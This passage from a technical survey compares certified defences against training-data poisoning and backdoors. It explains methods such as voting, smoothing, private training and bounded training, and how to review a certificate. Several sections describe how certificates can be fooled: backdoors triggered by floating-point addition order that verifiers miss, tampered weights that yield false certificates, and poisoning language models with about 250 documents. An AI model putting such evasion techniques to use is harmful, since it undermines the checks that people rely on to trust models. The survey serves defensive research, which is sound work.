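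On Dogfish, a task with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker who could flip up to 23 labels was able to change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same attacker. On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half of the test images against 175 flips, less than half the number that SS-DPA achieved by voting. In both tests, the certificate assumes the features are fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who could alter the images.

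Weber and colleagues found another case, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test input the most common label among the K training samples closest to it. They round distances to a fixed number of levels (200 in their experiments), which lets them compute the smoothed vote exactly under Gaussian noise. The computation time grows with the square of the number of training samples. On a spam dataset with 57 features per email, ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, and the method certified 33% to 42% of the emails on which the attack had succeeded. On MNIST it certified less than 2% of such images, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise digits.

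Both methods avoid sampling because the model is simple enough for the defender to calculate how noise affects its prediction. Nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network trained by gradient descent, so smoothing such a network still requires training many copies.

### Guarantees from private training

Some training methods are already random in a way that limits the influence of each sample. The usual definition is (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set B of possible models, it requires

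P(training on D gives a model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in B) + δ

The common way to achieve this for neural networks is DP-SGD. At each update, it picks a random batch, scales down any sample's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Because the batches and the noise are random, training on the same dataset gives a different model each time. A poisoned sample can change how likely each model is, but only within the limits set by ε and δ.

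Group privacy extends this guarantee to several samples. If the attacker changes r samples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(rε), and δ grows too. The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00001, it would allow 50 poisoned samples to make an outcome over three million times as likely. On a two-class task, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models trained with these settings would certify the prediction against only 14 poisoned samples.

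Ma and colleagues (2019) used this property to derive a guarantee that, as Jia and colleagues describe it, gives a lower limit on test accuracy after poisoning, averaged over training runs. Jia and colleagues tested it on ones and sevens with the values of ε and δ above. Against 50 poisoned samples, it certified nothing, while bagging certified 96.95%. Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a similar guarantee for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

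Liu and colleagues (2023) moved from average accuracy to individual predictions and tried to improve the group privacy calculation for DP-SGD. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, object that this calculation doesn't account for how several poisoned samples in the same batch can together shift the sum of the gradients further than one sample could. If the objection is right, the published radii are too large. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version of the calculation and compared their own method with both the original and the corrected version.

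Saxena and colleagues avoid the repeated multiplication by e^ε by directly calculating how much r changed samples could affect the distribution of trained models, using the smallest valid δ for every value of ε. The curve of these δ values, called a privacy profile, consists of the same hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea use, with β = e^ε. Software for privacy research can numerically combine the profiles of thousands of updates. Saxena and colleagues also check each mixture of insertions and deletions separately, because treating them all at once would give a looser bound. For 100 changes, there are 101 cases, from no insertions to 100, and the weakest result sets the certificate.

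A backdoor certificate then needs only one more profile, for Gaussian noise on the test image. The same method can add such noise to DPA. If the defender picks one of DPA's N models at random, R insertions or deletions can affect the chosen model with probability at most R/N. For a test-noise profile δ_b, the combined profile is

R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b

Saxena and colleagues also apply this formula to substitutions, but with a hash like DPA's, each substitution would have to count as two changes.

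On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their calculation certified more than earlier privacy-based calculations did for the same DP-SGD training. The certificates weaken with each pass over the data, because the poisoned samples can influence the model at every update. To estimate the vote, the defender also has to train many private models, each on the full dataset, whereas bagging trains each model on a small part of it.

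These guarantees differ in what they imply about a single trained model. A limit on expected accuracy applies only to the average across runs, so an expected accuracy of 80% is compatible with one run in five failing completely. A certificate for the vote guarantees that the right class stays the most common answer across runs, but almost half of the individual models could still be wrong.

A defender who deploys a single private model can use the definition directly. Suppose training on clean data gives the wrong answer for a particular input in 1% of runs. With ε = 0.3, three poisoned samples can raise this to at most 2.5%. This bound applies to the deployed model and, unlike the 0.1% error of a bagging certificate, limits how often the prediction can be wrong under attack.

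## Comparing what the guarantees cover and what they cost

A defender who wants a certificate has to decide which attacker it should cover, whether a small chance of error is acceptable, whether the certified model may be an ensemble, how much ordinary accuracy to give up, and how much computation to use. The table gives one result for each main method.

| Method | Attack covered, with certified accuracy where reported | Chance of error | Model certified | Accuracy without an attack | Computation | Figures from |
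|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | every pixel of every image by 0.0001, ones and sevens: 60% | none | one ordinary network | 95%, breast cancer | one run, 5 to 15 times slower | Lorenz and colleagues; accuracy from the MIBP-Cert paper |
| Abstract Gradient Training | about 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 retinal scans | none | one ordinary network, some layers frozen | no figure | one run, usually less than twice as slow | Sosnin and colleagues |
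| MIBP-Cert | every feature by 0.001, breast cancer: 94% | none | one small network | 95%, breast cancer | two optimisations per weight per update | Lorenz and colleagues |
| Whole-run program | 5 flipped labels among 100 | none | one linear model | no figure | up to an hour per problem | Sosnin and colleagues |
| Partition voting (DPA) | 10 insertions or deletions, CIFAR-10: 46.4% | none | vote of 50 networks | 70.2%, CIFAR-10 | 50 short runs, 75 minutes in total | Levine and Feizi; Wang and colleagues |
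| PECAN | insertions or deletions plus changes to the test input | none | vote that often abstains | 42.4%, malware (98.4% undefended) | 42 minutes per prediction with 100 ResNets | Zhang and colleagues |
| Bagging | 50 poisoned images, ones and sevens: 96.95% | 0.001 | vote of 1,000 networks | at least 96.95% | 1,000 runs on 50 images each | Jia and colleagues |
| RAB | small changes with a limited total ℓ2 size | 0.001 | vote of 1,000 noised networks | 56.7%, CIFAR-10 (59.9% undefended) | 1,000 runs | Weber and colleagues |
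| Bagging with noise | 2% of images and the test image by ℓ2 1, ones and sevens: over 45% | 0.001 | vote of 10,000 noised networks | below plain bagging | 10,000 runs | Rose and Oprea |

The certified accuracies can't be used to rank the methods, because nearly every row has a different attacker and many have a different dataset. "None" in the error column means no sampling error, and the column doesn't count rounding errors.

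The methods differ more clearly in the accuracy column. Bounding the training of an ordinary network does not itself reduce accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues say they aim to measure how sensitive an existing training procedure is, not to design a more robust one. But the bounds stay useful only if the defender trains with large batches, few updates or clipped gradients, which reduces accuracy indirectly. Voting methods reduce accuracy directly, since each member learns from less data.

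### FullCert and BagFlip

Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, which trains on random bags of samples and randomly replaces some of their features and labels. On Two-Moons, the attacker could shift every feature by increasing amounts. On MNIST ones and sevens, the attacker could poison an increasing share of the images by changing one feature or the label of each. The MNIST results for BagFlip came from its own paper. Each method gave useful certificates against the type of attacker it was designed for, but its guarantee did not extend to the other type.

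Both failures follow from how the threat models are defined. BagFlip counts changed features, so changing every pixel by 0.0001 counts as 784 changed features. FullCert limits the size of each change, and turning one pixel from black to white is 10,000 times its MNIST limit. The experiment therefore illustrates the two threat models but gives no evidence about which technique is stronger.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a direct comparison is impossible, and they give five reasons:

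- The two methods measure changes differently.
- BagFlip's guarantee holds only with high probability.
- BagFlip needs 1,000 trained models, and FullCert needs one.
- BagFlip certifies an ensemble, whose predictions differ from those of an ordinary network.
- BagFlip requires features with a limited set of values, while FullCert also accepts real numbers.

Only the different measures of change and the restriction on features prevent a comparison of certified accuracy. The chance of error, the extra models and the switch to an ensemble are drawbacks, and a defender would want to know what benefits come with them.

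The comparison table in their later paper, MIBP-Cert, includes both methods but omits the size of the network and training set each can handle, and BagFlip can handle much larger ones.

### Converting one budget into another

RAB is also probabilistic, but unlike BagFlip, it uses a distance that can be converted from a per-pixel limit. It limits the combined ℓ2 size of all changes to the training set. Rose and Oprea used this conversion to compare their own method with RAB. If each of d pixels can change by ε, the ℓ2 change to one image is at most √d × ε, and the combined change to m images is at most √m × √d × ε.

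Neither they nor Lorenz and colleagues apply this to FullCert, but the calculation is short. For a change of 0.0001 to all 784 pixels of all 13,007 ones and sevens in the MNIST training set, it gives

28 × 0.0001 = 0.0028 for one image

√13,007 × 0.0028 ≈ 0.32 for the whole set

Suppose RAB uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the winning class has at least 90% of the vote against 10%. Its certified radius is then

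(0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

This is twice the size of the attack, so RAB's certificate would cover every training set that FullCert's attacker could produce. A vote of 74% to 26% would be enough for that. RAB's certificate would also cover changes that FullCert's doesn't, such as altering one pixel of one image by 0.6.

Lorenz and colleagues say that they held out 2,000 training images for validation, which left FullCert with 9,831 and makes the total ℓ2 change 0.28. These counts are inconsistent, since 13,007 minus 2,000 is 11,007. Their test set of 1,938 images is also too small, because the standard MNIST test set has 2,163 ones and sevens. It has exactly 1,938 zeros and sixes, so the experiment may have used a different pair of digits from the one named. The conversion doesn't depend on this, because the full 13,007 images give the attacker the larger total.

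The paper also doesn't state how the pixels were scaled. The calculation above assumes brightness from 0 to 1, but another common choice is to divide by the standard deviation of the pixels, about 0.31 for MNIST. With that scaling, a budget of 0.0001 would be an even smaller change in brightness, and the total would be about 0.1.

FullCert's certificate also covers a change to the test image, while RAB's compares models on the same test image. Rose and Oprea's framework can cover this change by adding noise to the test image too. The square of the test budget is then added to the other squared budgets under the square root, and √(0.32² + 0.0028²) still rounds to 0.32.

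RAB's certificate applies to a vote among models trained on very noisy images, and the vote has to produce a clear enough majority. To match FullCert's certified accuracy of 60%, the correct class would need about 74% of the vote on 60% of the test images, with a margin for sampling error. This seems achievable, since Rose and Oprea's noised models certified over 45% of ones and sevens against an attack whose total ℓ2 size was about 50 times as large. Their small bags helped by leaving out most of the poisoned images, but the models still needed decisive votes.

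Lorenz and colleagues are right that FullCert and BagFlip have no common scale, but some probabilistic certificates do share a scale with FullCert. On this task, smoothing can cover all the changes to training images that FullCert covers, and more. FullCert's advantages are that its certificate has no sampling error and applies to one ordinary network.

### How large the permitted changes are

FullCert's budget of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. RAB's radius of 0.64 is hardly better against an attack that changes every pixel, because spreading it evenly over all the pixels of 13,007 images allows a change of 0.0002 per pixel, or a twentieth of a grey level. Covering a change of one grey level in every pixel would take a radius of 12.5. With the same 90% vote, the noise would need a standard deviation of 9.8, nearly ten times the range from black to white.

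A replacement image can differ from the original by up to 1 in each of its 784 pixels. That is an ℓ2 distance of 28, almost 90 times the size of FullCert's whole attack. In the earlier partition voting example, with 36 votes to 10, the certificate covered six such replacements.

The larger budget is usually more realistic. An attacker who contributes to a public dataset controls a few samples completely. If they could alter every sample, they would probably have write access to the whole dataset and would not be limited to invisible changes.

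FullCert's threat model fits measurement error better than it fits an attack, and the error budgets can be large enough to cover realistic measurement errors. On two classes of Iris flowers, MIBP-Cert certified every test prediction when each measurement could be off by a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone measuring a petal with a ruler could easily make an error of that size.

The batch size a defender should use also depends on which attacker the guarantee covers. In Abstract Gradient Training, a larger batch dilutes the influence of a fixed number of poisoned samples. FullCert's attacker alters every sample, so a larger batch doesn't dilute the attack. On Two-Moons with a budget of 0.01, FullCert's certified accuracy was 72.5% with batches of 50 or 100 and 70.5% with batches of 500 or 1,000.

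### What certainty costs in a vote

Comparing partition voting with bagging is the fairest way to measure the disadvantages of a deterministic guarantee, because both methods protect against replaced samples and certify an ensemble. If each model gets about 100 of the 13,007 ones and sevens, partition voting has 130 models, while bagging can use 1,000.

If all the models agree, the partition's certificate covers 65 insertions or deletions, or 32 replacements, since each replacement counts as two changes. Bagging covers 88 replacements, with an error probability of 0.001.

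Part of the difference comes from using a hash to assign images to parts. A defender who is sure the attacker can't insert or delete anything could assign them by their position in the file instead. Each replacement would then affect only one model, and the partition would cover 65 replacements. The rest of the difference arises because the attacker can aim each poisoned image at a different part of a partition, while bags are random, so some contain several poisoned images and others none.

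The comparison changes when the vote is closer:

- With 90% of the vote, the partition by position covers 52 replacements and bagging covers 59.
- With 60% of the vote, the partition covers 13 and bagging covers 6.

Sampling error weakens bagging's guarantee. A partition has no sampling error because its 130 votes are the whole ensemble. The deterministic method is therefore better for contested predictions and needs far fewer models, while bagging is better when the models nearly all agree. The two ensembles' vote shares on a given image should be similar, though perhaps not identical, because their members have the same amount of data.

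### Counting the computation

FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training each need one training run that also computes bounds. Sosnin and colleagues report that multiplying interval matrices takes at most four ordinary matrix multiplications, so FullCert's slowdown of 5 to 15 times is probably partly due to its less optimised software.

MIBP-Cert's optimisation problems took about 0.09 seconds each on Two-Moons with the smallest budget. The method solves two problems per weight, so the earlier example of a digit classifier with 79,510 weights would need 159,020 per update. At the same speed, one update would take about four hours. The actual time would be much longer, because each problem would also be larger.

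The number of models makes ensembles look more expensive than they are, since many of the models train on very little data. Counting the samples that all the models process in one pass over their own data gives a better comparison:

- Partition voting processes the same number as one ordinary network, because the parts don't overlap.
- Finite Aggregation processes 32 times as many in its largest setting.
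- Bagging on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 bags of 500 images, processes 10 times as many.
- Ten thousand bags of 100 images from MNIST come to 17 times as many.
- RAB with 1,000 models on the full training set processes 1,000 times as many.

This measure leaves out the overhead of starting each run, and small training sets may need more passes. Even so, bagging at 10 times the computation of ordinary training is comparable to FullCert at 5 to 15 times. Lorenz and colleagues' contrast between 1,000 models and one overstates the difference in training computation.

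Some probabilistic methods also need a long calculation to turn votes into a certificate. For BagFlip, the number of steps grows as d³ + k²d², where d is the number of features and k is the number of samples in each bag. MNIST images with bags of 100 require about 6.6 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. Rose and Oprea derived a formula that gives the same certificates in about k²s² steps, where s is the number of features the attacker may change in each sample. If the attacker may change one feature, this takes about 10,000 steps.

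Over a model's working life, the compute used per prediction may matter more than the compute used for training. A defender using 1,000 models runs 1,000 forward passes on every input, even when nobody needs a certificate. With FullCert, the deployed network makes ordinary predictions in a single pass and runs the bounded pass, which takes more compute, only when someone wants a certificate.

The more precise methods need extra computation for each certificate. MIBP-Cert solves one optimisation problem for each ordered pair of classes it compares, so a task with ten classes may require up to 90. The whole-run program of Sosnin and colleagues covers both the training run and the test samples, so certifying new inputs requires solving a new one.

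### The largest models so far

The largest network in the experiments with parameter bounds is PilotNet, which predicts steering angles, but Sosnin and colleagues bounded only the retraining of its dense layers. FullCert bounded the training of all three layers of a network for 784-pixel images. MIBP-Cert's default network has 662 weights on the 30-feature breast cancer data. Its network for the health survey is probably larger, because every possible answer has its own input. The whole-run program has handled a single linear layer with about ten weights and at most 320 training samples.

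Voting and smoothing have no such limit in their proofs, because they treat training as a black box. PECAN's timing test included ResNets, and RAB's experiments included pretrained image networks. These methods do need a useful model to be learnable from a small or noisy part of the data. For comparison, competitions for verifiers that assume the training data is trustworthy now include an image classifier with 138 million weights.

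None of the experiments with FullCert, MIBP-Cert, Abstract Gradient Training or Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework involves a language model, although Lorenz and colleagues and Sosnin and colleagues both mention models trained on huge, unchecked datasets as a reason for their work. Someone may have certified the training of a language model elsewhere, but these methods would need major advances to do it. Interval bounds loosen with every update and are already weak for ten classes, whereas a language model trains for a very long time and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. MIBP-Cert's bounds can tighten during training, but it solves two optimisation problems per weight, which would be infeasible for a network of that size. Splitting the training data into 50 parts would leave each of 50 language models with 2% of the text, and all 50 would have to run for every token.

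### Choosing a certificate

The attacker usually narrows the choice most, followed by whether the defender can deploy an ensemble.

- An attacker who can add, remove or replace a few samples calls for voting. Partition voting gives a deterministic certificate, and bagging often covers more replacements when the models agree. A small dataset rules out both, because each model would have too few examples of each class. So does a requirement to deploy one particular network.
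- If only the labels are in doubt, the models can share features learned from the unlabelled data, and partition voting can then withstand hundreds of flips. Smoothing a linear model gives a deterministic certificate without training any extra models. Neither certificate is valid if the attacker can also alter the features. The exact kernel methods suit tasks with few labels, but they certify an infinitely wide network.
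- Voting on separate parts of the data offers nothing against small changes to every sample. MIBP-Cert is the most precise choice for a small table of measurements. For images, the options are FullCert, with its tiny budgets, or RAB, if the defender accepts an ensemble and a small chance of error.
- A defender who must keep a single ordinary network can use Abstract Gradient Training, especially to retrain the last layers on new data. A long training schedule rules it out, as does any doubt about the data behind the frozen layers.
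- With a linear model and a few hundred samples at most, the whole-run program can find the worst possible attack. It is the only option that also shows exactly how much damage that attack does. Larger attack budgets can prevent it from finishing, though it still returns a valid bound.
- Missing or biased answers in a survey need a threat model that isn't based on distance. MIBP-Cert allows this for small networks.
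- A backdoor trigger in the test input requires a joint certificate. PECAN provides a deterministic one if the defender can handle many abstentions. If the trigger changes only a few columns of a table, splitting the features among the models may abstain less. Bagging with noise is the probabilistic alternative, and works best when the trigger is faint.
- When the training data is trustworthy and only the test input is at risk, none of these methods is necessary. An ordinary verifier or input smoothing covers much larger changes on much larger networks.

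## Checking that a certificate applies to the deployed model

A certificate is a mathematical statement about one exactly specified training procedure. The deployed model comes from software that shuffles data, rounds numbers and splits sums among thousands of processor threads. If the software differs from the procedure in the proof, the certificate may not hold for the deployed model, even if the proof is correct.

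### Seeds, data order and batch positions

Sosnin and colleagues state the conditions under which their whole-run certificates hold:

- Training starts from the same initial weights, whatever the attacker does to the data.
- Training goes through the samples in the same order.
- Each poisoned sample sits in the same batch position as the sample it replaces.
- Settings such as the step size stay the same.

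The earlier bound-based methods also assume fixed initial weights and a fixed order. In most software, a single random seed determines both, so retraining with a new seed requires a new certificate.

If a defender tries ten step sizes on untrusted data and keeps the best, poisoning could affect that choice. The certificate doesn't account for this, because it compares only runs that use the chosen step size. The defender should therefore choose settings such as the step size on trusted data, or before looking at any data.

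An attacker who inserts a sample can break the condition on batch positions. Take 12 samples in batches of four, and let the attacker insert a sample X at the start of the file:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | – |
| With X inserted | X, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 12 |

One insertion has changed every batch and added an extra update, so a certificate for one altered sample in the whole dataset doesn't cover it. The cap in Abstract Gradient Training applies to each batch. Each of the first three batches differs from the original by one replaced sample, so a certificate for one arbitrary replacement per batch would cover the insertion if the software discards the incomplete last batch.

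However, most training software shuffles the data. Shuffling 13 samples usually gives a completely different order from shuffling 12, even with the same seed. The new batches may then share few samples with the old ones, and a small cap on the difference between them would not hold.

Deletion causes the same problem, because Abstract Gradient Training's bounds for removed data assume that the other samples stay in their batches. A company that relies on such a certificate when a user withdraws their data would have to retrain with the user's places in the batches left empty, instead of reshuffling the remaining data.

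Some methods avoid the problem. When a single batch contains the whole dataset, no sample can move to another batch. The kernel methods don't follow the training steps, so they have no data order to fix. In partition voting, an insertion affects only one model, and the proof already allows for that model's vote being wrong. Bagging needs no fixed order because its proof covers the whole distribution of random draws.

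### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. Single precision, the usual format for training, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Rounding can make a certifier's bounds slightly too narrow and the network's computed output different from the output in the proof.

Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that FullCert has this weakness because PyTorch doesn't support sound floating-point arithmetic. They believe the effect is negligible in practice and point to earlier certifiers with the same limitation.

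Their belief is plausible, but FullCert's budget on MNIST is so small that rounding error isn't obviously negligible in comparison. A unit in the first layer adds up 784 products of a weight and a pixel. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of up to 0.00000006, so the worst-case error in the sum is about 784 times that, or 0.00005, times the total absolute value of the products. The attacker can change the sum by up to 0.0001 times the total absolute value of the weights. For an all-white image the two totals are equal, so the worst-case rounding error is about half the effect of the attack. The real error is probably far smaller, because handwritten digit images are mostly black and rounding errors tend to cancel. FullCert's bounds also contain a lot of slack, but no one has proved that the slack always exceeds the rounding error.

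The problem gets worse if the defender compresses the trained network to 16-bit numbers before deployment. In the common half-precision format, each operation can have a relative error of up to 0.0005, five times FullCert's MNIST budget.

### False certificates from rounding

Researchers have found false certificates for finished networks. In an early example, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard adjusted the brightness of test images until the images lay almost exactly at the certified distance from a change of class, where a tiny error is enough to make the proof wrong (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020).

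In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) took unaltered test images and moved each one towards another class until the network's prediction changed. They then ran a certifier to check whether any change of that size could alter the prediction. On an ordinary network for handwritten digits, a method based on the mixed-integer solver Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. The bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a much smaller network.

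These rates overstate the danger in normal use because every test was at the exact distance where the prediction changes. Jin and colleagues also measured that distance with rounding, so some of the attacks may have been slightly too large. When they repeated the test with a strict upper limit on the distance, for linear classifiers trained on digits, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

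The whole-run program of Sosnin and colleagues also uses Gurobi. Retraining can confirm any attack the solver finds, but the bound that serves as the certificate has no equally simple check. An exact method also leaves no margin between the bound and the true value, so even a small error can make the bound invalid.

Even a looser certifier can issue false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one that bounds how fast a network's output can change, and found some. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it calculates with exact fractions, so only the network itself rounds. For normally trained networks, the false certificates involved input changes of at most about 0.000002. At the usual budgets, a search of certified test images found no false certificates.

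The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights, adding 1,000,000 to the input of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, adding such a large number to a small one rounds off the small one's last digits, and the later subtraction can't restore them. The network's accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

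An attacker who can change only the training data would find it hard to produce such weights, but a supplier who wants a certificate for a bad model could set them directly. The published cases are therefore more worrying when the person presenting the certificate also built the network.

### What the remedies cost

The error in a certified radius depends on the data and the number of operations, so subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not sound. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the computed radius was more than 0.1 too large.

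Outward rounding is sound for the certifier's own calculation because it rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. When Jin and colleagues computed radii for random linear classifiers this way, their attack's success rate fell to zero.

Rounding inside the network needs a separate allowance. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores for any permitted input, and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. The resulting certified accuracies were:

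| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, using extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The extra measurements come from also running the network in double precision, which gives a tighter estimate of the error. Few certificates are lost except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change. Other methods can lose more. With the verifier DeepPoly, even a lenient allowance for rounding cut certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 3%. Both methods kept all their certificates in double precision but certified nothing in half precision.

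Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that produced these figures is a separate implementation without a formal proof.

These remedies all apply to inference. In bounded training, rounding errors would widen the weight intervals just as poisoning does. In the one-weight example, an interval grows by half at each update even on clean data, so an initial rounding error of 0.00000006 would grow to more than 0.6 after 40 updates. The width added by the attacker grows at the same rate and usually starts thousands of times larger, so accounting for rounding should widen the intervals only slightly more unless the attack budget is tiny.

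### Random noise on a real computer

Rounding also causes a problem for randomized smoothing, whose proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar inputs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this overlap can almost disappear when a computer rounds the values.

When software adds noise to a pixel and rounds the sum, the last digits of the result retain some information about the original brightness. A classifier can test for a suspected brightness by subtracting it from the result, adding it back and checking whether the number has changed. Voráček and Hein used this test to build a one-pixel classifier that received a certified radius of 1.26, although a point 0.82 away belonged to the other class. They also built an image classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although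 every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The trace in one pixel is weak, because about 99% of the noisy values for one brightness could also have come from a slightly different one, but the evidence adds up over many pixels. The same argument should apply to RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set. If an attacker changes ten pixels in each of 100 training images, the overlap could fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004. A normal training algorithm wouldn't be designed to detect such traces, but RAB's proof is supposed to hold for any algorithm.

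Voráček and Hein fix the problem by working in whole grey levels. Their software draws whole-number noise directly from random integers, so the noisy image has no extra digits that could reveal the original. When the defender reused the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the usual method. Fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Certified accuracy for standard networks changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bagging doesn't have this problem, because it draws whole samples from a list and adds no noise to them.

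### Random numbers and independent samples

A probabilistic certificate also depends on the quality of the random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) considers an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator. By changing one bit in every 64 in NumPy's default generator, such an attacker could make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. NIST's recommended tests for random numbers, at their default settings, didn't detect the change.

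Threat models for poisoning don't include this attacker, but the result still matters to a reviewer because it shows that standard tests of a generator don't establish that it is safe for certification. A bad generator could give a deterministic method poor starting weights, but the bounds would still be valid for those weights.

The samples also have to be independent, and an ordinary programming mistake can break this. Suppose a defender trains 1,000 models for bagging on eight machines, and all eight start from the same seed. Each machine then draws the same 125 bags. If the models all agree, the software counts 1,000 independent votes and puts the winner's true share above 0.993. With only 125 different bags, the correct lower bound is 0.946. In the earlier task with 13,007 images and bags of 100, the software would report a certificate covering 88 replaced images instead of the correct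 76.

### Training that doesn't repeat exactly

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that two training runs give the same weights, because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format can't store 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, software and batch size, and sometimes from run to run.

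In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid in a digit classifier a backdoor that reacts to the order of addition instead of to the image. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one such network was 98.11% accurate when it classified ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it classified them one at a time.

All ten verifier configurations tested, including several versions of β-CROWN, missed both the hardest backdoor based on the order of addition and a backdoor that reacts to numerical precision. As with Murray's networks, the attacker has to control the weights.

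Outward rounding doesn't solve this problem. The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a huge number. In that order every step is exact, so an outward-rounded interval contains only 512. If the huge number is added first, all the ones are lost to rounding, and the result is 0. An error bound that holds for every order would include both results, but would have to allow an error of about 1,000 in either direction. Szász and colleagues conclude that a practical verifier will need strong assumptions about where the network runs, and ideally a deterministic environment whose exact order of operations it can follow.

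A deterministic certificate describes what training would have produced on other datasets if everything else had stayed the same. That condition fails if the hardware changes the order of addition, and small differences in one update carry over into all the later ones. In partition voting, for example, even models whose data the attacker never touched could come out slightly different, which could change a close vote.

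PyTorch and similar libraries have deterministic modes, in which an operation gives the same result each time on the same system. These modes are usually slower because they avoid some of the fastest parallel routines, and the slowdown depends on the network and the hardware. They also don't guarantee the same result on a different processor or software version. Probabilistic methods tolerate this variation better, because they can treat it as another part of the random draw if it is independent from one model to the next.

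### Proofs that a training run took place

Someone who receives a model and a certificate also needs to know that the model came from the certified run. An audit can check this. The developer records the dataset, the seed and the weights at regular points during training, and an auditor reruns the training between some of those points. If training isn't exactly repeatable, the auditor has to accept small differences in the weights, which leaves the developer some room to cheat.

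A cryptographic proof of training lets an auditor verify how a model was trained without rerunning the training. The developer publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the weights, then proves that the stated algorithm produces those weights from that data. Anyone can check the proof, potentially without seeing the data. Generating the proof takes far more computation than training alone.

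Both methods can detect tampering with the training code or the final weights, which poisoning certificates don't cover. But neither shows that the model is robust, because training correctly on poisoned data passes the audit and still produces a poisoned model. A robustness certificate therefore complements a proof of training. The proof ties the deployed weights to a particular dataset and procedure, and the certificate bounds the effect that changes to that dataset could have had on the model.

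### Counts or percentages

A valid certificate is of little use if real attackers can exceed its budget. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of several sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of their data. They are 0.025% of a million documents but only 0.000025% of a billion. A budget that sounds strict as a percentage can therefore allow far more poisoned documents than an attacker needs, and a defender who tests only against 1% poisoning may overlook an attack that uses far fewer documents.

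A rough calculation suggests why the number of poisoned samples might matter more than their percentage of the dataset. If training uses each sample once, one poisoned sample directly moves a weight by at most the step size times its clipped gradient, divided by the batch size. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. More clean data adds more updates, but those may not undo the change if clean text never contains the trigger.

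The best unit for the budget depends on what limits the attacker. A count fits someone who pays for each web page they publish in the hope that a developer will collect it. A percentage fits a contractor who labels 2% of the data, since that share stays the same however large the dataset is. Reporting both the count and the percentage lets a reader compare the certificate with either attacker.

Partition voting and bagging certificates also scale differently. Partition voting needs at least 500 models to cover 250 inserted documents, even if all the models agree. With 500 models, each would train on 0.2% of the data. Bagging with a fixed bag size tolerates a fixed percentage of replaced samples, so the number of replacements it tolerates grows with the dataset. With bags of 100 and the unanimous vote from the earlier example, it would cover about 6,800 replacements in a million samples. This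 is useful only if 100 samples are enough to learn the task, and a language model needs far more.

The 250-document result shows that an attack of that size succeeded, but a better attack might need fewer documents, so the result can't establish a safe budget.

### How to review a certificate

A reviewer can check most of these points without repeating the whole study:

1. **Read the threat model.** Write down how many samples the attacker may change, by how much, and whether labels, insertions and the test input are included. Convert the budget into familiar units, such as grey levels or number of documents. Check whether the count applies to the whole dataset or to each batch, and which earlier data or pretrained layers the proof takes as clean.

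2. **Compare the result with a trivial predictor.** As with FullCert's 60% on MNIST, the gain over always giving the same answer may be small. If only some of the data is suspect, the reviewer should also compare the result with a model trained without it.

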